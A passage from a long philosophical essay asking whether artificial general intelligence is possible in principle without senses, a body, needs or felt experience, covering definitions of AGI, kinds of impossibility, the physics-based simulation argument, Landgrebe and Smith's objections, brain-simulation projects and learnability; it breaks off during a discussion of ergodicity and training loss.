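# Is artificial general intelligence possible in principle without animal-like experience?

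## General intelligence, experience and kinds of impossibility

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do, or could learn to do, the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for decades about whether anyone could build one. Some think the only obstacles are technical: too little data or computing power, and methods nobody has found yet. Others think general intelligence depends on something that humans share with other animals and that machines lack, such as senses, a body, a childhood, hunger or feelings.

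Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, touched on the dispute in 1950 with the example of strawberries and cream. A machine that has never eaten anything can describe the botany of the strawberry and the chemistry of its smell, and can give any number of recipes. A person who has eaten one also knows what it tastes like and may want another. The question is whether the machine lacks only a pleasure or also lacks part of the person's ability to think. Turing allowed that engineers might make a machine enjoy the dish, but added, in a passage quoted in *Can Machines Be Conscious*, that "any attempt to make one do so would be idiotic". He thought the lack mattered mainly because it contributed to other inabilities, such as the difficulty of friendship between people and machines. The main disagreement is still over how far lacking an experience also means lacking abilities.

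### Two versions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Gubrud meant systems usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001, for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Goertzel and Pennachin put more weight on learning, and said such systems should learn to solve problems that the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation".

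Some definitions of AGI still require a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, while others require only that it be able to learn those skills. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, uses the first definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the popular definitions by this difference and by the scope of the tasks, which ranges from any task at all to only the important things that humans can do.

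The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu publicly moved from one version to the other. In *AGI is impossible* (The Hinternet, 2025), he read the "can do" version literally. About 870,000 people, most of them in Uzbekistan, speak Karakalpak, a Turkic language, so speaking it is an intellectual task that humans perform. ChatGPT could not do it in March 2025, and when Smith-Ruiu asked about the language, it sometimes gave him mislabelled Turkish examples. He expected AI to handle standard Karakalpak by 2027, but he pointed out that villages also have unnamed dialects and families have private idioms. In one family, twin boys call cows "bows" because they enjoy the face their mother makes. He granted that engineers could adjust the machine for any one of these, but argued that infinitely many adjustments would always remain. He concluded that humans could never have AGI in this sense, and that anyone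 who announced it would be making an arbitrary call.

After critics replied, he accepted in a follow-up in The Hinternet that defenders of AGI had never meant this. He wrote that they would do better to speak of a system "capable in principle of learning" any intellectual task. Such a system need not know Karakalpak in advance, but when it first encounters the language, it has to analyse the sounds and grammar, make informed guesses about the syntax and learn to converse, as a human linguist does.

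The change removes most of the original argument's force. No fixed set of skills can cover an endless supply of tasks, and no human's does, since nobody speaks all the village dialects, but this doesn't rule out an ability to learn. The twins' word seems harder because a machine outside the car never hears it. Yet Smith-Ruiu's first essay describes how a machine might learn it: with recording devices everywhere and implants in people's brains, AI could learn the rules of every such game as soon as the players did. He thought this the worst outcome of all, but it implies that the obstacle is lack of access. On his account, the machine would still lack the feeling that goes with the word, which is a claim about experience more than about language.

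One of his complaints still applies after the change. If "could learn" includes retraining by a team of engineers, a program that knows only English would count as an AGI, because somebody could always retrain it on Russian. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, distinguishes covering many tasks from adapting to a new one without a human redesigning or retuning the system. On a strict reading of the "could learn" version, only this unaided adaptation counts as learning.

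The two versions also overlap. People learn languages, so a system that can do everything people do can also learn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes a current definition that counts learning new skills as one of the tasks, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports much the same about the Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. But a system that can learn anything may so far have learned very little, so the "can do" version is stricter, and no individual human meets it.

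### Intellectual tasks and everything else people do

Smith-Ruiu admitted a slip of his own. Partway through the first essay the word "intellectual" had dropped out, and he had begun to write about anything that humans do. A great deal hangs on the word. General intelligence, according to *Learning to Play*, allows people to cook, read, argue, do mathematics and enjoy a film. Mathematics is plainly an intellectual task. Enjoying a film takes feelings, and if an AGI has to enjoy films, a machine without feelings fails by definition and nobody needs an argument. On the narrower wording, a critic who thinks that feelings matter has to show what a machine without them would get wrong. (Smith-Ruiu himself doubts that anyone can separate the two, because human wishes lie behind even the purest calculation.)

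Definitions and tests of general intelligence also differ on whether to include bodily abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests include seeing and hearing but leave out touch and motor skills, on the ground that these measure the quality of sensors and actuators rather than the mind. Burnell and colleagues include motor movements among the outputs that a system may need to produce. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak went further and proposed a coffee test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, which no system could do without some kind of body. Aaronson (2011) gives a good reason to be wary of such tests in a footnote to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. If a test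 of intelligence includes touch, smell, dancing and sport, many intelligent humans will fail it.

One can also define "intellectual" so narrowly that it covers only office work. Smith-Ruiu accuses AGI's defenders of doing this, and gives a healer in the mountains of Madagascar as an example of someone they leave out. The complaint is fair, because treating the sick and learning a craft both take thought, and an AGI that could do neither would fall well short of the range of human abilities.

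Matching the human range of abilities is different from being built like a human. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that anyone can study, which Bakshi (2026) calls a sample of one in *What General Intelligence Requires*. Bakshi therefore counts a property as a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it, not if humans merely happen to have it. Sleeping, breathing and growing up in a family might each matter to thinking, but we can't establish that from the fact that humans do them. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems, and that those systems have processes humans lack.

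People disagree even about whether human intelligence is general. Goldfeder and colleagues think that evolution made humans specialists. They point to Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, who is much weaker than computer programs that are not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Whichever side is right, AGI can still mean a system that matches the human range of abilities, though "general" may overstate how broad that range is.

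### Kinds of impossibility

"AGI is impossible" can mean at least four things, and they differ enormously in strength.

Logical or conceptual impossibility is the strongest kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a claim as logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic; an impossible claim leads to a contradiction. The halting problem is an example from computing. Suppose that a program, the checker, could tell for every program and every input whether the program would eventually stop or run for ever. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to predict what that program will do when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When the contrary program is given its own text, it runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever.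 The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist, however much money or ingenuity is spent on building one.

Something can be free of contradiction and still break the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemology of Modality* defines physical possibility as consistency with the laws of physics. The idea of a perpetual motion machine, which would keep doing work without any supply of energy, contains no contradiction, but the machine is physically impossible because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics.

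In cases of computational impossibility, a method exists that would give the right answer, but it takes too long. Aaronson contrasts writing down a thousand-digit number, which takes a few minutes, with counting up to it. A machine that counted a billion numbers a second would need at least 10^990 seconds to reach it, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Computer scientists therefore study how the number of steps grows with the size *n* of a problem. If *n* is 1,000, a method that takes *n*² steps needs a million of them, while a method that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^301.

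The last kind of obstacle is merely technical. Humans cannot land on Mars today because they lack the spacecraft, the experience and perhaps the money. But no law of logic or physics forbids a landing, and it would not take an astronomical number of steps.

Something is impossible *in principle* if logic, the nature of the thing or the laws of physics rule it out, whatever resources and knowledge we had. It is *impractical* if logic and physics allow it but we lack the data, computing power, models, methods or money. Computational impossibility therefore counts as impractical, although it can be nearly as final as impossibility in principle, since a computation that needs 10^990 seconds can't be finished on any budget.

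Claims about one kind of impossibility in AI are easily confused with claims about another. Aaronson illustrates this with an imaginary table. People judge each other to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, at most 10^20 bits on his generous estimate. The table lists every possible conversation up to that length, each paired with the reply a particular human would give next. It would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that looked up its replies there could in theory pass any conversational test, and computability theory cannot exclude such a program. A sceptic might claim instead that every program which passes must be about as wasteful as the table. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this in 2011, and language models that converse at length on ordinary data-centre hardware now count heavily against it. The mathematician Gil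 Kalai suggested a subtler position to him, that an efficient program may exist but take an exponential amount of work to find.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* likens AGI to a perpetual motion machine and argues that no mathematics can model a system as complex as the brain. In reply, Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) separates a "Logical Cannot" (there cannot be any such mathematics) from an "Epistemic Cannot" (nobody currently knows any). Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot but support it with evidence for the Epistemic Cannot. They cite the halting problem as their example of a mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof about brains.

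### Five things called experience

The term "animal-like experience" covers five things that usually occur together in a healthy animal, though each can occur without some of the others.

Sensory input is information from the world that arrives through eyes, ears and skin, or through a camera and microphone. Bodily interaction means acting on the world with a body and sensing what happens. A ceiling security camera has sensory input without bodily interaction, since it cannot push a cup to find out whether it falls. A life history is a continuous past that has shaped what the system is now. A factory robot with a fixed program interacts with car doors all day but has almost no life history, because handling them does not change how it works. Needs are conditions that a creature has to maintain to keep existing, such as food and warmth. A bacterium has needs, though few people think it feels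 anything.

A system has felt experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, when there is something it is like to be that system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the feeling of a scraped knee, the visual experience of colour and the taste of chocolate. A dreamer can have vivid felt experience while lying still with closed eyes.

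Locked-in syndrome shows why anyone arguing that general intelligence requires experience has to specify which kind. People with the syndrome are awake and aware but can move little more than their eyes. They have senses, a past, needs and feelings, and they go on thinking with almost no bodily interaction. An adult mind can therefore work without much present use of a body. The case doesn't show whether that mind could have developed if the person had never moved at all, and "requires a body" can mean that a mind needs one to develop or to keep working. The claim that machines have no experience is also too broad, because some have cameras and some have arms. Whether any machine feels anything remains controversial.

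### The master argument

Arguments that a machine's lack of experience bars it from general intelligence share a common form. Let E stand for any one of the five:

1. Full general intelligence requires E.
2. No machine can have E.
3. So no machine can have full general intelligence.

The form is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, provided that E means the same thing in both. Its meaning can easily shift without anyone noticing. Someone might support premise 1 by pointing out that children learn by handling objects, and premise 2 by pointing out that nobody knows how to make a machine feel. The conclusion does not follow from these two observations, because a robot could handle objects whether or not it felt anything.

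Rejecting either premise blocks the conclusion. People who reject premise 1 can accept that machines will never have E and still expect AGI, because they think machines could gain the same abilities another way. People who reject premise 2 can agree that AGI requires E and try to build machines that have it.

Premise 1 is trivially true if the definition of general intelligence already includes E. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a view on which a system that met every benchmark without subjective experience would only simulate intelligence. They set it aside because no test could prove it wrong. Adopting this view would make premise 1 true of felt experience by definition, but the conclusion would then no longer bear on what a machine could do. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at what a system accomplishes and ignoring how. Aaronson likewise separates the question of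 whether a program that passed every test would be conscious from the question of whether anyone could write such a program. He suspects that many people who call AI metaphysically impossible really have the second, practical question in mind.

Premise 2 has to cover every possible machine. Campero and colleagues propose a scale for grading objections to the idea that digital systems could be conscious, and apply it to 14 examples. Some objections challenge only computational functionalism, the view that the way a system processes information determines whether it is conscious, so they leave conscious machines possible. Others raise serious practical difficulties. Only the strongest objections imply that digital consciousness is strictly impossible, and even those might not apply to a non-digital machine. Defining machines as lifeless things, as Landgrebe and Smith do, does not support the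 premise either. Rapaport points out that people once practically defined machines as things that do not think, and that even John Searle, a leading critic of AI, counted human bodies with their brains as machines.

Premise 2 often means only that no machine has E yet, or that nobody knows how to supply it at a reasonable cost. The conclusion is then only that AGI is impractical. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, argue that the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, depend on embodiment and self-awareness as well as on language, invention and complex inference. That is a version of premise 1. But their claim about chatbots is only that the current limitations lie in a lack of embodiment and an apparent lack of awareness. If they are right, today's chatbots fall short of the human range, and a chatbot in control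 of a capable robot might come closer to it.

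## The argument that physics leaves no barrier

The strongest argument that AGI is possible in principle starts from the fact that a brain is a physical object. If a computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as we like, it can simulate a brain, and so do whatever intellectual work that brain does. Someone who accepts this argument does not have to decide whether general intelligence requires a body or a childhood, because a simulation of an adult's brain would include the traces that childhood left, and engineers could simulate a body for it or connect it to a robot.

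The argument needs a principle about what computers can simulate, and people often reach for the wrong one.

### Procedures and physical systems

In the mid-1930s Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed the Church-Turing thesis. It concerns effective methods, which are procedures that a person could follow by rote with pencil and paper, given enough paper and time. Long division is an example. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did such work, and Turing imagined a machine to do it instead. The machine moves along a paper tape and reads one square at a time. It has a finite number of internal states, and its current state and the symbol on the square determine what it writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. Turing also proved that one universal machine can do the work of any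 other Turing machine once it has that machine's program. Today's computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory.

Few logicians doubt the Church-Turing thesis. Several definitions of an effective method that look nothing like Turing's pick out exactly the same functions. But the thesis is about what a clerk can do, and a brain might do something that no clerk could. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Jack Copeland gives the example of an imaginary accelerating machine. It takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over the second, a quarter over the third and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two moments. Such a machine could solve the halting problem. It would write down 0, run the program in question, and change the 0 to 1 if the program ever stopped, so the answer would be on the tape after two moments.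 Nobody has shown that physics permits this machine, but the thesis does not exclude it, because no clerk could work that way. For the same reason, the thesis does not exclude a brain that works in some equally exotic way.

People who overlook this commit what Copeland calls the Church-Turing fallacy. They infer from the thesis, and from the belief that the brain is a mechanism, that a Turing machine can simulate the mind. In *Computationalism, the Church-Turing Thesis, and the Church-Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini finds what may be the earliest case in John von Neumann's work. Philosophers on both sides of the AI debate have reasoned in much the same way. John Searle, who denied that running a program could produce a mind, and Paul and Patricia Churchland, who were much friendlier to AI, all appealed to "Church's thesis" to argue that a computer could simulate the brain.

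The argument about brains depends on a principle about physical systems that Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. The principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computing machine that works by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. A finitely realizable system is, roughly, any object someone could experiment on. A machine works by finite means if each step involves only a finite part of it and follows a rule that someone could write out in full. The simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the machine from the original, even statistically.

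An ordinary Turing machine cannot meet this standard in classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has infinitely more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, and showed that it could perfectly simulate any system whose states have finitely many dimensions. He had some reason to think that real objects are like this. If the theory of black holes is right, a region with surface area *A* has a finite number of distinguishable states, at most exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*), where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a sphere 18 centimetres across, about the size of a head, the exponent is roughly 10^68.

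A weaker principle is enough for AGI. In *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) discuss a version on which a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. They name it partly after Stephen Wolfram, who published a similar idea in the same year as Deutsch. Thinking continues despite caffeine and the constant random motion of molecules, so it can hardly depend on infinite precision.

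### From a simulated brain to an intelligent machine

With the physical principle in place, the whole argument runs:

1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system to any accuracy.
3. So a universal computer can simulate a human brain to any accuracy.
4. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, can do the intellectual tasks that the brain can do.
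5. So a computer can, in principle, do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can.

No single brain can do everything humans can do, so the computer would have to simulate many brains to meet the strict "can do" version of AGI. One simulated brain may be enough for the "could learn" version.

The argument does not assume that the brain is a computer. Computers can simulate things that do not compute, such as planets in orbit. A defender of the argument can therefore reject the computational theory of mind, which Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, defines as the claim that the mind is a computing system.

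Premise 4 is the functionalist step. Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The usual objection, which Searle made famous, is that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so we should not expect a simulated brain to think. But whether a simulation reproduces a thing depends on what the thing is. Rain wets people because water lands on them, and a weather program produces only numbers that describe the water. The product of a calculation, however, is itself a number, so a program that simulates a pocket calculator and displays 12 when someone enters 7 + 5 has added 7 and 5. Similarly, a simulated mathematician who produced a valid proof would have produced a real proof, which other mathematicians could check and use. Rapaport argues more generally that emulations can sometimes be "the real thing", particularly when they emulate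 information processing, as in thinking.

Some tasks require both computation and physical action. A simulated cook could work out what to add to a sauce but would need a robot arm to stir it. That is why premise 4 mentions inputs and outputs.

The premise also claims less than functionalism does. AGI was defined earlier by what a system can do or learn to do, so a critic who insists that the simulated mathematician only simulates thinking would still have to admit that it proves theorems. Whether it would feel anything is a separate question. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird thought the answer depended on whether one accepts functionalism. A functionalist, in his view, should regard consciousness as a computational process, while an opponent can hold that computers only model it, as they model the weather.

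### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility thesis

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that this argument does not address the real obstacle. They are strict materialists, so they agree that the mind is physical. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that an AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human's, and that the only way to engineer it is to write software that emulates the human "neurocognitive system". This requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves, but they argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the human neurocognitive system is one. They conclude that AGI is impossible, and add that even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow is impossible and always will be.

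Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. They say this describes all organisms and all of inanimate nature. Their argument would apply even to a computer with senses, a body, feelings and a long history, because the supposed obstacle is the mathematics that any computer needs.

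Landgrebe and Smith replied directly to the argument from physics in October 2026, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They state its first half in quantum-mechanical terms. An isolated system changes over a time *t* according to the operator *U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/*ħ*), where *H*, the Hamiltonian, encodes the system's energies and forces. A universal quantum computer can calculate this change to any precision, so it can simulate the brain. (Real brains are not isolated, but Deutsch thought that no real system could be completely isolated, and his proof covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings.) Landgrebe and Smith then raise three objections.

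The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, which is one objection to the argument. Deutsch presented it as an empirical principle with the same status as the conservation of energy or the third law of thermodynamics. No experiment can refute such a principle directly, but physicists give it up if a more specific theory that contradicts it survives testing. Deutsch wrote that the question of whether nature obeys his principle "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. In 2019, Copeland and Shagrir considered a bolder thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of any system's behaviour. They knew of "not a shred of evidence" that it is false in the actual universe, but thought it premature to call it true.

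They also describe some possible counterexamples. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from a computable state and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can calculate, though no one yet knows whether physics allows such a starting state. István Németi and his collaborators designed a thought experiment in which a computer stays on Earth while its user flies into a slowly rotating black hole. Gravity slows the user's clock relative to the computer's without limit, so the computer can finish an infinite calculation in a finite time on the user's clock.

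None of this comes close to showing that AGI is impossible. A sceptic would have to show that the brain relies on some uncomputable process and that general intelligence requires it. Even then, engineers might build a machine that used the same process. Copeland regards it as an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no effective method can calculate. Landgrebe and Smith do not base their case on this possibility, and say that a complex system's dynamics may well be computable once they are known. The objection therefore leaves premise 2 unproved, but it does not establish any barrier to AGI, in principle or in practice.

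The most serious objection is that nobody knows enough to apply the quantum formula to a human brain. Doing so would require the brain's Hamiltonian, the initial state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and a description of the environment with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has the equations or could measure the initial state. An ordinary computer couldn't store that state either. Describing the joint quantum state of *n* particles generally takes 2^*n* numbers, even if each particle has only two states, so 10^26 particles would require about 10^(3 × 10^25) numbers. A quantum computer could represent the particles more directly, but it would still need something like 10^26 quantum bits.

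Deutsch notes that an experimenter can prepare a quantum system in any permitted state but cannot in general find out by measurement what state a system is in. So nobody could, even in principle, read off the exact quantum state of a particular living brain. But AGI requires only some state that amounts to a working mind, not a perfect copy of a particular person at a particular moment.

The rest of the objection is about practice, and Landgrebe and Smith come close to saying so. They write that simulability in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. They expect the models to stay out of reach for good, because they do not think the human mind can create the required mathematics. If they are right, no computer simulation of a brain will ever exist. But a simulated brain would work if its builder knew enough, unlike a perpetual motion machine, which would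 fail however much its builder knew. By the definitions given earlier, the simulation is therefore impractical rather than impossible in principle.

The argument from physics shows at most that a suitable program exists among all possible programs. It gives no method for finding one, so anyone who predicts AGI within a decade or a century needs other evidence.

Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one trajectory, or course of events. They hold that brains and their surroundings are non-ergodic, which means roughly that a single history need not resemble the average over many, so the simulation would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But each human brain also follows one trajectory, and nobody can accurately forecast the world. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human brains still respond adequately to situations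 in such an environment without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. An exact simulation would respond as the brain does, so it would have this ability too. It could also do more than replay one life, because different inputs would produce a different course of events. The objection might matter to someone who wanted to use a simulated brain for forecasting, but it is an obstacle to AGI of either kind only if it is also an obstacle to human intelligence.

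### Abilities without a copy

The problem of the 10^26 particles arises only if AGI requires a copy of the brain, and Rapaport denies that it does. He thinks the aim is to build something *functionally equivalent* to a brain, and he distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation computes the same function by any method, while an emulation follows the same procedure, perhaps down to the same data structures. If one person multiplies 25 by 16 with long multiplication and another turns it into 100 times 4, both get 400, but the second simulates the first without emulating them. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers need only simulation, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on the same theme: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

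He also asks whose brain would be copied. There is no generic human brain, and people's abilities vary considerably. An AGI's abilities have to fall within the human range, but they don't have to match any individual's.

Landgrebe and Smith often demand more of machines than anyone demands of people. They want self-driving cars to have a level of reliability that only a mathematical proof could provide. Rapaport replies that human drivers have never offered such a proof, and that the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that conversation programs will miss puns and respond to desperate calls for help by asking routine questions. Rapaport points out that people miss puns too, and that a person under pressure can mishandle an emergency.

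They also argue that any approximate model of a complex system is bound to fail, because its results diverge from reality exponentially fast. Weather models do behave like this. A small error in today's measurements grows until, after a few weeks, the forecast no longer matches the actual weather. But the model still produces plausible weather, with fronts and storms in sensible places. If a simulated person behaved in the same way, the simulation would soon have different thoughts from the original. That would make it useless for predicting that person, but it wouldn't prevent AGI. The simulation would still have to avoid states that no working mind could be in, and nobody yet knows how accurate it has to be to do that.

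Rapaport's complaint that Landgrebe and Smith confuse what is mathematically impossible with what is not yet known also applies to their view of future mathematics. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model. But they think that modelling complex systems would take an advance even greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as concluding that this advance will never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He says that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He adds that Thurner and colleagues, the specialists whom Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems, reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as algorithmic.

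The argument from physics supports the existence of a program with human abilities because an accurate simulation of a brain would be one. It does not show that any simpler program has them, so someone who follows Rapaport in not requiring a copy of the brain has to look at what AI systems can do. Rapaport thought the language models of the time only appeared to reason and remember, but his point was that nobody had shown those abilities to be uncomputable. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine cannot learn them from data, which is a claim about learning and does not depend on physics.

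### How far brain simulation has got

Researchers who simulate brains work at a coarser level than quantum states. Most model each neuron as a unit that receives signals and sends them on, or as a small electrical circuit. They work from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, or from less complete data about cell types and connections. It is unknown whether this level of detail captures everything that matters for thinking, but it reduces the problem from simulating 10^26 particles to simulating a far smaller number of neurons.

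The OpenWorm project has worked on simulating the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A much larger model, based on the fruit fly's published connectome, has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. According to Human Progress, in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but it had no body for its motor signals to move.

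In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated fly body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The model received sensory signals from the virtual body, which walked and did several other things. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company contrasted its approach with earlier projects that had relied on reinforcement learning instead of real brain data. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and reward.

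Two weeks later, a group led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that a walking virtual fly is weak evidence of an accurate fly brain model. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network that translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, which made the fly walk. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon had also used reinforcement learning to join the parts of its simulation. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that almost any random network might produce a walking fly under those conditions, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model did better. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that it was "not a full blown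 copy of a fly".

The worm experiment shows that the trained connection between brain and body can produce much of the behaviour, though the fly's connectome may still have contributed. Researchers therefore need to run the same test with a scrambled or foreign brain before they credit the brain model with the behaviour. Turaga also noted that connectome models leave out the physical properties of individual neurons and the chemicals that adjust how neurons communicate.

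The largest of these simulations includes some of that missing physical detail but has no behaviour. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese collaborators presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, with between 9 and 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The researchers divided each neuron into many compartments. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the program simulates the flow of ions and the changes in voltage inside these compartments while the cortex is at rest. Nobody has shown that the model sees, learns or decides anything. In a news release quoted by GeekWire, Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, called it "a technical milestone" that made much larger models look achievable.

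The model runs on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. Fugaku takes about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The cortex is only part of the animal's brain. The whole brain has around 70 million neurons, according to Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI*, and a human brain has about 86 billion. If the computing time grew only in proportion to the number of neurons, and the machine had enough memory, Fugaku would need a little over three days to simulate one second of a human brain at this level of detail. It would also need a synapse-by-synapse map of a whole human brain, which no one has made.

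## Whether general intelligence can be learned from data

Engineers built today's language models by training neural networks on examples rather than by copying a brain. A neural network is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them a little at a time so that the network makes smaller errors. Some setting of the numbers might make a network generally intelligent, but training might never find it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that training can't find it, because past examples are a poor guide to the situations an intelligent system will meet. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that the search would take far too long. Both arguments would apply even to a robot with senses, a body and a long childhood, because it too would have to learn from what had already happened.

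### What a neural network can represent

Both arguments are consistent with the claim that a large enough network could represent the right behaviour. The simplest relevant network passes some input numbers *x* to a row of units, called the hidden layer. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function *σ* to the result. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' results, *g*(*x*) = *C* · *σ*(*Ax* + *b*), where *A* and *C* contain the weights and *b* the constants.

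George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, proved in 1989 that such networks are universal approximators. According to the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error *ε*, however small, some network of this kind stays within *ε* of *f* everywhere in the region, provided that *σ* is not a polynomial. The reason is easiest to see when *σ* is S-shaped. Subtracting one S-curve from another that rises slightly earlier leaves a bump, and enough narrow bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

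The universal approximation theorem seems to imply that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some neural network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck. But the theorem gives no method for finding the network's weights from a finite set of examples. It also covers only a bounded region, so a network that closely matches a wave between 0 and 10 may be badly wrong at 11. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed function to approximate, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that intelligent behaviour is such a function.

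The theorem does help to identify what the disagreement is about. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable, beyond what a network can represent, or not a computational matter. He finds that a surprising number are really about learning. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that language models lack a model of how the world works. A large enough network could represent such a model, so Guerzhoy takes the dispute to be about whether a network can learn one from text.

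### One history and many

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about learning depends on the idea of ergodicity. Suppose that a thousand people each roll a die once, while another person rolls a die a thousand times. Both averages will be close to 3.5. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories that might have happened. For a quantity *X* that varies with time *t*, this means:

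lim(*T*→∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average along a single history as its length *T* grows without limit. The right side is the expected value, the average across all possible histories. If the left side doesn't converge, or converges to a different value, the process is non-ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads multiplies their money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. These factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous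 winners account for the high average.

Machine learning also relies on averages. In training, engineers minimise a program's average error on *n* examples:

(1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

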